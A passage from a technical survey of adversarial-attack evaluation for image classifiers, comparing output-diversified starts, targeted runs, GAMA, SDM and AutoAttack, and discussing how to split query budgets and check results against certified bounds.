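A uniformly random start changes every pixel but hardly changes the network's output, so nearly all runs in the previous section's linear model move towards the same rival class. Starting from a random corner of the allowed box, where each pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ up or down, barely helps, raising the typical shift in a logit difference from about 1% to 1.8% of the shift the attack can achieve.

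Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, drew random starting points around an image and compared a robust CIFAR-10 model's logits at those points. The average distance between two logit vectors was 0.38, and a couple of PGD steps increased it only to 0.43. With their own way of choosing starting points, the average distance was 6.41.

### Output-diversified initialisation

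Their method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), chooses a random direction in the space of logits instead of the space of pixels. Each run has three stages:

1. Draw a weight $w_i$ between $-1$ and 1 for every class, including the true one.
2. Take two steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_i w_i z_i(x^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

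3. Run the attack from there with its usual surrogate loss.

For example, if "truck" gets a weight of 0.9 and "ship" gets $-0.8$, the run will tend to start at a point where the network gives "truck" a higher score and "ship" a lower one. The next run draws new weights. In half of all runs the true class gets a positive weight, so the first two steps may make the model more confident in the right label. This does no harm if the attack then reaches an adversarial point that other runs miss.

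Two steps of length $\epsilon$ can move a pixel from one edge of its interval to the other. Longer initialisations didn't help. Tashiro and colleagues tried up to 16 steps with various step lengths, and the mean robust accuracy after 20 runs was always between 44.42% and 44.47%.

ODI doesn't help in the one-dimensional example from the first section. Any set of weights is as likely as the same set with all its signs reversed, so each run is equally likely to start at either edge, and two runs succeed 75% of the time, as with uniform starts. ODI helps in the harder version, where a uniform start succeeds only 13% of the time because it has to land close to one edge. ODI still starts half its runs at that edge, which raises the success rate of two runs from 25% to 75%.

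A step of ODI takes about as much computation as a step of PGD, so in the PGD comparison Tashiro and colleagues ran two fewer steps of PGD after the two steps of ODI. The table shows robust accuracy after 20 runs of PGD and the mean $\ell_2$ distance after 10 runs of Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack. Two extra steps make no practical difference to the computation that the second attack needs.

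| Adversarially trained model | PGD, uniform starts | PGD, ODI | Carlini-Wagner, random starts | Carlini-Wagner, ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

On the CIFAR-10 model, changing the starting points lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points without extra computation, about four times the reduction from 18 or 19 extra uniform starts on the two CIFAR-10 models in the previous section. The ImageNet distance fell by 16%, a large improvement for an otherwise unchanged minimum-norm attack.

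ODI's results were worse on MNIST. In an earlier version of the paper, it made the mean distance on the MNIST model slightly larger, 2.238 against 2.218, and with targeted runs the distance was 15% larger. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that gradient masking is the cause. ODI uses gradients to choose its starting points, so it may do worse than plain noise when the gradients are unreliable.

The 400 steps of ODI and PGD on the CIFAR-10 model lowered robust accuracy slightly more than the 180,000 steps of tuned PGD that Gowal and colleagues ran on the same model, which lowered it to 44.51%. A tuned version of ODI, with 20 runs of about 150 steps, lowered it to 44.00%. This version also started with a step size of $\epsilon$ and divided it by ten after 50 steps and again after 100, so part of the improvement may come from the schedule.

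### One wrong class per run

ODI leaves it to chance which wrong class a run climbs towards. If each random direction favoured one of nine wrong classes with equal probability, nine runs would miss any given class 35% of the time, and 20 runs would still miss it 9% of the time. MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019, removes this uncertainty by using a different surrogate loss in each run:

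$$L_t(x') = z_t(x') - z_y(x')$$

where $t$ is the wrong class that the run aims at. After one run for each wrong class, the attack can go through the classes again from new random starts.

In the one-dimensional example, the run aimed at class 1 ends at the right edge and fails, but the run aimed at class 2 moves left from any starting point and succeeds. Two targeted runs therefore always find the adversarial point, while two random starts find it 75% of the time.

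Gowal and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that

- the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed region,
- the allowed region is convex, and
- the attack makes at least one run for each of the $C-1$ wrong classes.

MultiTargeted then finds the point with the highest possible margin loss, and so it finds an adversarial point whenever one exists. The reason is that the margin loss is the largest of the $C-1$ logit differences:

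$$\max_{x'} \max_{t \neq y} L_t(x') = \max_{t \neq y} \max_{x'} L_t(x')$$

The right-hand side lets the attacker maximise each difference separately. A linear function on a convex region has no local maxima below the global one, so each of these runs reaches its global maximum if it has enough steps. A run on the margin loss is not guaranteed to do so, because its gradient at each point is that of whichever difference is largest there.

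The $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls are convex, even after clipping to valid pixel values, but the region allowed by an $\ell_0$ limit is not. Gowal and colleagues give two-dimensional examples with a linear classifier and a non-convex region in which the margin loss works better, but shifting the input slightly reverses which loss works better.

Real networks are only roughly linear within the radius, so the theorem gives reason to expect good results but doesn't guarantee them. The table compares random starts and targets at equal compute, with 1,000 steps in every run. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD for each model but left MultiTargeted at one fixed setting, which gives PGD a small advantage.

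| Model | Total runs | PGD from random starts | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 180 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 180 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Madry and colleagues, MNIST | 1,800 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| Madry and colleagues, MNIST | 180 | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| Gowal and colleagues, MNIST | 180 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small MNIST model | 180 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

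Varying the target class works better on CIFAR-10, and random starts work better on the larger MNIST models. The last row suggests that linearity is the reason, because the small MNIST model behaves more linearly than the other two and varying the target works better there too. On a strongly curved loss surface, a run can get stuck even when it targets the right class, so it needs several starts. With 180 runs, MultiTargeted made only 20 attempts at each class. When Gowal and colleagues gave it 180 attempts per class, which took nine times the compute, it nearly matched random starts on their larger model (92.05%) and did slightly better on the model from Madry and colleagues (88.45%).

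ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for every image, so running the attack once for each is rarely practical. The usual shortcut is to target only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. This gives up the guarantee, but Gowal and colleagues found that attacking as few as two targets worked better than the same number of PGD runs on all three ImageNet models they tested. A ResNet-152 with "denoising" blocks looked more robust than the standard version under PGD, but about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

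### Nine targets against five random starts

The paper that introduced AutoAttack has the largest comparison of the two approaches. Croce and Hein ran APGD and FAB both with five random restarts and with one run targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Outside MNIST, targeted APGD left a lower robust accuracy than APGD with random restarts on 35 of 36 models, and targeted FAB left a lower one than FAB with restarts on 29 of 32.

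Targeting improved APGD by a median of 2.5 points. Both the targeted and untargeted runs used the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, but the targeted version replaced the leading rival's logit with the target's and had a slightly different denominator. Targeting improved FAB by a median of only about 0.3 points, which makes sense because ordinary FAB already considers every rival class at each iteration.

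This isn't a comparison at equal compute, because nine runs of 100 iterations are nearly twice as much work for APGD as five. Still, four more random starts would hardly have closed a gap of 2.5 points on an ordinary adversarially trained model, since going from five runs to ten lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 points or less on the two CIFAR-10 models in the previous section. The effect of extra starts is harder to judge for the models with the widest gaps. Two of these, the feature-scattering and adversarial-interpolation models, have gaps of nearly 12 points each and probably mask their gradients, so extra starts might have helped more there.

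Untargeted FAB may even take more computation than targeted FAB, because it computes a gradient for every logit at each iteration, while the targeted version needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits. For this reason, Croce and Hein couldn't run untargeted FAB on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so they tested it on fewer models.

The order on MNIST was again the opposite. Random restarts were better for APGD on six of nine models and for FAB on eight of nine, even though they had fewer runs.

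### GAMA

In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tried to get the benefit of targeted runs without going through the classes one by one. Their attack, GAMA, maximises

$$-p_y(x') + \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The first two terms are the margin between probabilities instead of logits. The third rewards any change in the probabilities compared with the original image, and its weight $\lambda$ falls linearly to zero during the run. GAMA thus starts with an altered loss and ends with the one that the attacker cares about.

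Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2$$

The function has a low peak of height 1 at $x = -1$, a dip at $x = -0.37$ and a higher peak of height 5.8 at $x = 1.37$. A climb from $x = -2$ with short steps stops at the low peak. Adding $\lambda(x+2)^2$ with $\lambda = 1$ removes the low peak and the dip, so the same climb continues to about $x = 1.70$. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the peak moves back to $x = 1.37$, and the run follows it. A new random start could also reach the higher peak, but only if it landed to the right of the dip.

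On ten CIFAR-10 models, Sriramanan and colleagues compared random starts with runs aimed at the five highest-scoring wrong classes. Each run took 100 steps, so this comparison has the equal number of runs that the AutoAttack one lacks. These are the robust accuracies, averaged over the ten models:

| Attack | One run | Five random starts | Five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with DLR | 54.84% | 54.56% | not given |
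| MultiTargeted | – | – | 52.77% |
| GAMA | 52.96% | 52.76% | 52.53% |

MultiTargeted with five targets did 1.8 points better than APGD with five random starts, so the larger number of runs can't be the main reason for Croce and Hein's result. But a single GAMA run was nearly as good as the five targeted runs, and it beat five APGD runs on all ten models. GAMA also shortens its steps during the run, as APGD does, so simply having a step-size schedule is unlikely to explain the difference.

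The bottom row compares starts and targets within one attack. Four more random starts improved GAMA by 0.20 points, and using targets instead of random starts improved it by another 0.23. Both gains are small compared with the 1.9-point gap between single runs of APGD and GAMA. Much of the gain from targeted runs on these models therefore seems to come from making up for a loss function that leads untargeted runs towards the wrong class.

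### Hybrid APGD

In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity applied the same idea more simply in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for APGD's initialisation and DLR for its main loop. As they describe it, the initialisation only computes a gradient before the main loop begins, so cross-entropy appears to determine only the direction of the first step. But that step has length $2\epsilon$ and takes nearly every pixel to an edge of its allowed range.

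A plausible explanation is that the cross-entropy gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises all the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the first step doesn't focus on a single wrong class, whereas the margin loss and DLR do. Reversing the order, with DLR first and cross-entropy second, was much worse on nearly every model.

Variant A+ adds a few more preliminary steps. Each step picks the class with the tenth-highest logit, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely class, and pushes the image away from it. Once the chosen class stops changing, the attack switches to ordinary DLR. The formula for the preliminary steps raises the true class's logit relative to the chosen class's, which is an odd way to begin an attack. Any benefit must come from the starting point these steps give the main loop, much as in ODI.

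The table gives robust accuracy for three of the models, all WideResNet-28-10 networks, with one run of 100 steps for each untargeted attack. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
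| SVHN | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% |

On the CIFAR-10 model, Variant A+ took 275 seconds and targeted APGD took 1,938, about seven times as long for a further 0.15 points. Over all twelve models that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested, the average gap to targeted APGD was 0.93 points for plain DLR, 0.33 for Variant A and 0.15 for Variant A+. Targeted APGD was the strongest single attack on every model.

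Running Variant A+ in addition to the targeted attack hardly helps. On the CIFAR-10 model, it lowered robust accuracy from 67.29% to 67.25%, a difference of four images in 10,000. Variant A+ is therefore useful mainly when targeted runs require too much compute.

### SDM

In *SDM*, a preprint from May 2026, Liu, Hu and colleagues go further and change the loss many times within a run. They start from the problem that cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one. On a robust ResNet-18, PGD with cross-entropy failed on 190 images for which a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, kept within the same radius, succeeded. Cross-entropy was on average 0.105 higher at PGD's failed points than at the other attack's successful ones. SDM (Sequential Difference Maximization) failed on only 20 of those 190 images.

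SDM's first stage lowers the probability of the true class. The later stages maximise a ratio. As long as the attack hasn't succeeded, stage $n$ uses, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator,

$$\frac{p_\tau - p_y}{p_\tau - p_{(n)}}$$

where $p_\tau$ is the highest probability of any wrong class and $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$th-highest probability overall. Suppose the true class has 0.40, the leading rival 0.30 and the third class 0.20. For $n = 3$ the ratio is $-0.10/0.10 = -1$. If 0.05 moves from the third class to the leading rival, it rises to $-0.05/0.20 = -0.25$. The cross-entropy stays the same, because the true class still has 0.40. SDM thus rewards a change that brings the attack closer to success and that cross-entropy ignores.

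After five stages, the attack returns to the first loss and begins a new cycle from the point it has reached. This resembles a warm restart, but SDM resets the loss and keeps the step size constant at $2/255$. A run of 500 steps has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage.

Liu and colleagues compared 500 steps of SDM with 500 steps each of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner variant, and with ten APGD restarts of 50 steps. They used a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 with four kinds of training and a radius of 8/255. These are success rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack:

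| Training method | PGD | APGD, ten restarts | Carlini-Wagner | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.55% | 57.28% | 56.28% | 58.79% |
| MART | 48.47% | 49.37% | 53.70% | 54.43% |
| HAT | 46.91% | 47.66% | 50.63% | 52.92% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 45.96% | 49.28% | 51.04% |

On the MART model, SDM beat APGD by 5.1 points, but the Carlini-Wagner baseline also beat APGD, by 4.3 points, without SDM's stages or cycles. Carlini-Wagner beat APGD on the HAT and LOAT models too. Switching from PGD to APGD with ten restarts gained less than one point on each of the four models, while switching from PGD to Carlini-Wagner gained 3.7 to 5.2 points on MART, HAT and LOAT. The choice of loss evidently mattered more than the restarts on those three models.

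APGD probably used cross-entropy in these tests, since it broke almost every image that PGD broke and only a few others. If so, the table doesn't show how SDM compares with APGD under a better loss such as DLR, or with targeted runs. SDM's clearest result is on the ordinary adversarially trained model, where it beat both APGD and Carlini-Wagner by at least 1.5 points. Its steps never shrank, so a step-size schedule can't explain that lead. Tuning may explain some of it, because Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and they call this dependence on tuning the attack's main limitation.

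SDM's lead also depends on the radius. On the same ordinary model, it was ahead of APGD at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. At 16/255, APGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%, and APGD stayed slightly ahead at 20/255 and 24/255. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that SDM was best at every radius.

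## Dividing a compute budget between steps, restarts and attacks

At two queries per step, a budget of 1,000 queries allows one PGD run of 500 steps, five runs of 100 or ten runs of 50. Cinà and colleagues set a maximum number of queries for every attack in AttackBench, their framework for comparing attacks. Earlier papers proposing new attacks had compared them with older ones using different numbers of queries, which could unfairly favour one attack.

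Query counts usually leave out tuning. They are also the same for ten short runs as for one long run with the same total number of steps, even though a GPU with spare capacity can do the short runs in parallel.

A fixed-radius attack can stop querying an input once a run has broken it. If the first of ten runs breaks half the inputs, each later run needs at most half as many queries as the first. A minimum-norm attack can't stop early, because the next run may find a closer adversarial example.

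### One long run or several short ones

Suppose a run of $K$ steps breaks a given input with probability $p(K)$. A budget of $B$ steps pays for $B/K$ runs, so the earlier formula for repeated runs becomes

$$1 - (1 - p(K))^{B/K}$$

The table applies this to two invented inputs and a budget of 500 steps, or 1,000 queries:

| Runs | Input A, one run | Input A, all runs | Input B, one run | Input B, all runs |
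|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 500 steps | 13% | 13% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 of 100 steps | 12% | 47% | 50% | 97% |
| 10 of 50 steps | 10% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| 20 of 25 steps | 4% | 56% | 0% | 0% |

On input A, most starts lead to the wrong peak and the run settles there quickly, so new starts help much more than extra steps. On input B, nearly every start leads towards an adversarial point, but the run needs more steps to reach it. Ten runs of 50 steps are best for A but poor for B. For a test set with equal numbers of inputs like A and B, five runs of 100 steps would be best, with an average success rate of 72%.

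Two results on the TRADES model for CIFAR-10 come close to a fair comparison with equal compute. According to Gowal and colleagues, the model's public leaderboard lists a robust accuracy of 56.53% under 1,000 sign steps of constant size. Their PGD attack split 1,000 steps into 20 runs of 50 and reduced accuracy to 54.05%. They had tuned their attack, so the restarts may not explain much of the difference. Their largest PGD attack on this model took 180 times as many steps and lowered accuracy by only another 0.35 points.

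### Tune with one run, then add restarts

Gowal and colleagues consider it unclear how best to divide limited compute between steps and restarts. As a rule of thumb, they suggest tuning the optimiser, surrogate loss and step size with a single run, then adding as many restarts as the budget allows. Testing 30 settings with one run each takes 30 runs per input, compared with 300 if each setting gets ten starts.

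The rule can pick the wrong setting. Suppose one setting always breaks the same 60% of inputs. Another always breaks 50% and has a 25% chance per start of breaking each of a further 20%. After one start, the first setting leads 60% to 55%, but after ten, the second leads 69% to 60%. The best two or three settings are therefore worth trying with several starts each before using the rest of the budget.

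The tuning runs should also be as long as the final runs. A constant step of $\epsilon/50$ lets a pixel travel $10\epsilon$ in 500 steps but only $\epsilon$ in 50, which is half the width of its allowed interval. A schedule that first cuts the step after 250 iterations never cuts it in a run of 50. Gowal and colleagues' schedule cuts the step at fixed fractions of the run, which avoids the second problem but not the first. APGD avoids both because its first step is long and its checkpoints scale with the run's length.

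### AutoAttack's fixed division

AutoAttack leaves the user nothing to divide. Each of its gradient-based runs has 100 iterations. The last column estimates the cost for an image that survives all four attacks:

| Attack | Runs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 200 |
| Targeted APGD with the difference of logits ratio | 9, one per target class | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | about 2,800 |
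| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 1 | 5,000 |

The figure for FAB is a total of about 9,800 minus the figures for the other three attacks. That total follows from AutoAttack's average query counts in tests by Scionis and colleagues. Under $\ell_\infty$, for example, AutoAttack used 192 queries per image on a model where no image survived and 6,687 on one where 67.8% did.

About half of the queries on a surviving image therefore go to an attack that uses no gradients, and none go to random restarts. (In their introduction, Croce and Hein mention five restarts for each gradient-based attack, which conflicts with the composition they give later.)

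On ordinary adversarially trained models, most of this variety looks wasteful. Targeted APGD alone left 59.54% robust accuracy on the model from Carmon and colleagues, and all four attacks together left 59.53%, a difference of one image in 10,000. The variety matters more when gradients are an unreliable guide for the attack. The k-winners-take-all defence, for example, makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the input changes. Against this defence, targeted FAB broke no images, targeted APGD left 32.34% robust accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. All four attacks together left 18.50%.

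Even that estimate was far too high, since robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein gave Square Attack ten random restarts of 10,000 queries each. This took 20 times as many queries as the single run in AutoAttack. Both the number of restarts and the length of each run increased, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

In 2020 tests on 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. The reduction was more than ten points on 13 models. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, which had 52.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its developers had reported 52.81%, using a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Their attack used 72,000 queries for each surviving image, over seven times as many as AutoAttack, and the results differed by about three images in 10,000.

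The 180 runs may not all have been plain random restarts, since 180 is also 20 runs for each of nine wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues used that split for MultiTargeted, also with 200 steps per run.

Models that make random choices during prediction need a different division of the budget. For these models, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each APGD step, so a 100-step run takes 4,000 queries instead of 200. They drop FAB because it returns points so close to the boundary that a small random change can restore the right label. They also replace the nine targeted APGD runs with a single untargeted one. Much of the budget goes to repeated gradient measurements at the same point, which leaves less for new starts and targets.

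### Forty steps instead of 100

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, saved compute by cutting APGD from 100 steps to 40, reasoning that vulnerable images can often be broken in fewer steps and that extra steps don't help much on robust ones. He acknowledges that some borderline images survive the shorter attack, and estimates that his robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench.

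This half point doesn't measure only the effect of the shorter runs, because Wang also left out FAB and tested only a quarter of the CIFAR images. With 2,500 images and a robust accuracy of around 70%, the sampling error alone is about 0.9 points.

Shortening an APGD run leaves fewer updates with small steps and makes late halvings easier to trigger. If the attack halves its step at every checkpoint, a 100-step run makes 29 updates with steps of $\epsilon/8$ or less, while a 40-step run makes only 11. Some of the last checkpoints in the 40-step run are three updates apart, so a single update that fails to raise the loss triggers a halving. In the 100-step run, the last checkpoints are six updates apart, and the 75% test allows one failure.

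Wang argues that his comparisons remain fair because he used the same attack settings on every model. That holds only if the shorter attack misses about as many adversarial examples on each model. His defence can change its output abruptly when a small perturbation changes an intermediate prediction, so attacking it may take more steps than attacking the models he compares it with. He partly addresses this by also attacking two substitute models and running Square Attack. His reported improvements range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and differences in how many examples the attack misses could affect the smallest of them.

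### The Attack Optimality Index

AutoAttack's division is the same for every norm and every budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues instead used measurements on a set of models to decide which runs justified the queries they used. They began with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN and APGD-min, though not all of them support every norm. Each attack made one ordinary run, up to five random restarts and nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. DDN and ALMA don't support random restarts. No run could use more than 1,000 queries, or 500 steps.

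For each image, the smallest distance found by any run in the pool defines what Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. An attack's score depends on how close its robustness-perturbation curve comes to the frontier's curve. They take the measure from AttackBench and call it the Attack Optimality Index:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min} - A_*}$$

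Here $\rho(0)$ is the model's accuracy on clean images, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest radius at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero. $A_a$ is the area under the attack's curve between 0 and $\epsilon_{\min}$, and $A_*$ is the area under the frontier's curve over the same range. An attack that never succeeds has $A_a = \rho(0)\,\epsilon_{\min}$ and scores 0, while an attack that matches the frontier scores 1, or 100%.

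The three attacks on five invented inputs in the first section can serve as a small pool. Their best distances are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.3, so $\epsilon_{\min}$ is 1.3 and the area under the frontier is 0.80. The first attack's area up to 1.3 is 0.84, which gives

$$\frac{1.3 - 0.84}{1.3 - 0.80} = 92\%$$

The second attack scores 100%, even though its distance for input E is 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the third attack. The index excludes everything beyond $\epsilon_{\min}$, so an improvement on the hardest input can't raise the score. With 1,000 images, this makes little difference.

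More importantly, the index depends on the pool, so a score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better. Suppose we add a fourth attack that finds a distance of 0.1 for input A, where the others found 0.3. The second attack's index drops from 100% to 93%, although its own results haven't changed.

### Choosing runs by gain per query

Scionis and colleagues build their ensembles with a greedy algorithm, which always takes the option that looks best at that moment. It starts with no runs and considers every way of giving a single run more queries, in multiples of 100. For each option it computes

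$$\frac{\text{increase in the mean index}}{\text{queries added}}$$

and takes the option with the highest value. For example, extending a run by 100 queries for a gain of 0.03 points is better value than adding a 400-query restart for a gain of 0.10. The algorithm repeats this until it has spent the budget or no option improves the index.

It can add a restart of an attack only if the ensemble already includes that attack's ordinary run, and it can't give a targeted run more queries than the run targeting the next higher-scoring class.

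The mean index comes from 17 training models. Scionis and colleagues also tested the ensembles on 13 held-out models, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. The mean index on the held-out models was always within 0.4 points of the training result, so the choices carried over well to similar models. However, the pool contains only gradient-based attacks and nothing comparable to Square Attack, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't faithfully test models with masked gradients.

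### How much of the budget went to restarts

This is how the algorithm divided 12,000 queries per image:

| Norm | Ordinary runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs | Share spent on restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 42% |
| $\ell_1$ | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 | 78% |
| $\ell_2$ | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 | 33% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 | 73% |

The next table shows how raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries affected results on the held-out models. The last column gives the average drop in robust accuracy at the radius AutoAttack normally uses. There is no such radius for $\ell_0$.

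| Norm | Mean index, 4,000 queries | Mean index, 12,000 queries | Drop in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 97.1% | 99.3% | – |
| $\ell_1$ | 97.8% | 98.9% | 1.5 points |
| $\ell_2$ | 98.8% | 99.6% | 0.5 points |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.1 points |

Under $\ell_\infty$, restarts took nearly three quarters of the budget, yet tripling the budget broke only about one more image in 1,000. Robust accuracy didn't change on seven of the 13 models. The algorithm kept adding restarts despite the small gains because it compares options by gain per query and has no minimum gain below which it stops. After 4,000 queries the index was at 99.3%, so at most 0.7 points remained, and restarts were usually the best way to gain a little more.

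Under $\ell_1$, the increase in budget is also close to a test of restarts alone, because restarts received 7,800 of the 8,000 additional queries. Nearly all of the gain there, 1.1 points in the index and 1.5 points in robust accuracy, must therefore come from restarts. Under $\ell_\infty$, restarts received 6,900 of the 8,000.

Scionis and colleagues don't report an ensemble built without restarts, so it isn't clear how much worse the alternatives would have been. Targeted runs might have achieved nearly the same gain under $\ell_1$. One could find out using only the distances they recorded, by removing the restarts from the algorithm's options, building a new ensemble, and scoring it against the same frontier.

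The frontier has to stay the same in that test because it includes the restarts' own results. If one restart ends slightly closer to an image than every other run, an ensemble without it can't reach 100%. Some of the apparent value of restarts may therefore come from small differences in convergence. But the same is true of targeted runs, which outnumber restarts in the pool by at least nine to five, so the make-up of the pool alone can't explain why targeted runs are absent under $\ell_1$. The rule on targeted runs may have contributed, because the algorithm can reach the fifth target only after spending compute on the other four, while it can add any restart directly.

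The experiment also doesn't show whether ten runs of 50 steps are better than one of 500. The algorithm could choose from at most five restarts of each attack, none longer than 500 steps. For smaller budgets, Scionis and colleagues recorded distances partway through 500-step runs. A restart with 100 queries is therefore the first 50 steps of a 500-step run, before its schedule has shrunk the steps much. A complete 50-step run with its own schedule might have done better.

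Most of the restarts the algorithm chose were long. Under $\ell_\infty$, it used 3,600 queries on restarts of APGD-min with the difference of logits ratio, an average of at least 720 queries per restart.

### Against AutoAttack

With 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's index on all 13 held-out models under $\ell_1$, 12 under $\ell_2$ and 10 under $\ell_\infty$. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii per model and interpolated linearly between the results. The interpolation adds some error, and some of the differences under $\ell_\infty$ are only about 0.1 points.

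At AutoAttack's usual radius, the ensembles reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by an average of 1.5 points under $\ell_2$ and 0.6 points under $\ell_1$. Under $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack reduced it by 0.2 points more than the ensembles, using no random restarts and an average of at most 6,691 queries per image. Its fixed division of the budget is therefore hard to improve on for a single $\ell_\infty$ radius. For a complete curve of robust accuracy against radius, ten AutoAttack evaluations can use far more queries than one 12,000-query ensemble.

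Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new model with an established one. The 12,000-query ensemble contains the 4,000-query one, so an evaluator can run the smaller ensemble first and continue the same runs later. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established model's curve after 12,000, they recommend rejecting the new model, because more queries can only lower its curve. That rejection could turn out to be wrong if someone finds a much better attack on the established model, since this would lower the established model's curve too.

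## Checking how close the result is to the smallest perturbation

A restart curve can flatten while many breakable inputs remain, because the same blind spot can defeat every run.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* contains a clear case where extra restarts didn't lower robust accuracy even though the estimate was too high. One of its comparison models is a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 whose training perturbs the weights as well as the images. On this model, PGD left 53.92% robust accuracy after one run of 100 steps, the same after ten runs, and 53.87% after one run of 1,000 steps. (The exact tie between one run and ten is odd, since nine extra runs broke 37 images in 10,000 on the ResNet-18 from Mahdi and colleagues.) Six attacks with different losses, each using 100 steps per run, together left 49.80%, so the estimate from ten PGD runs was at least 4.1 points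 too high.

The six attacks give only another upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The evaluator also needs a lower bound to judge how far this upper bound is from the true minimum.

### An MNIST model with a proof

Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained an MNIST model in a way that lets a verification method prove many of its predictions robust. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, the proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Croce and Hein attacked the same model. The table converts their percentages into images, out of 10,000:

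| Evidence | Robust accuracy | Images still classified correctly | Excess over the proven number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.38% | 9,838 | 506 |
| APGD with DLR, five random starts | 94.77% | 9,477 | 145 |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 93.97% | 9,397 | 65 |
| All four AutoAttack components | 93.96% | 9,396 | 64 |
| Proof | 93.32% | 9,332 | 0 |

After the five APGD starts, the true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 93.32% and 94.77%. Without the proof, an evaluator might have concluded that 94.77% was close to the true value, because the other gradient-based attacks gave similar results: targeted APGD left a robust accuracy of 94.88%, APGD with cross-entropy 95.32%, and FAB with five random starts 95.60%.

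Square Attack then broke at least 80 images that had survived all five APGD starts. More starts might have broken some of them, since five failures on an image only bound $p$ below 45%. But the agreement between the gradient-based attacks was clearly misleading. On eight of the nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack likewise beat every gradient-based attack, including the versions with five random starts, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. On the ninth, robust accuracy was already 0%.

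The three gradient-based components of AutoAttack added only one image to Square Attack's total. AutoAttack broke 442 of the 506 images that the proof leaves undecided, so it found at least 87% of the breakable ones. At most 64 breakable images remain, so the reported robust accuracy is at most 0.64 percentage points too high. A better attack might break some of these 64, and a better proof might show that others are safe.

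Few evaluators can narrow the range this much. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) warn that certified lower bounds often badly underestimate robustness, especially for models that weren't trained with certification in mind. Their benchmark therefore reports only the upper bounds from attacks. For an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the certified lower bound may be too low to help much in judging the attack.

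### How an exact solver works

On a small enough network, a solver can find the smallest perturbation exactly. Many networks consist of linear layers separated by ReLUs, which map an input $s$ to $t = \max(0, s)$. If we knew the sign of every ReLU's input, the network would be linear, and finding the nearest misclassified point under $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

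Mixed-integer programming adds a variable $a$ for each ReLU, which must be 0 or 1 and stands for the unknown sign. If the ReLU's input can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the constraints are

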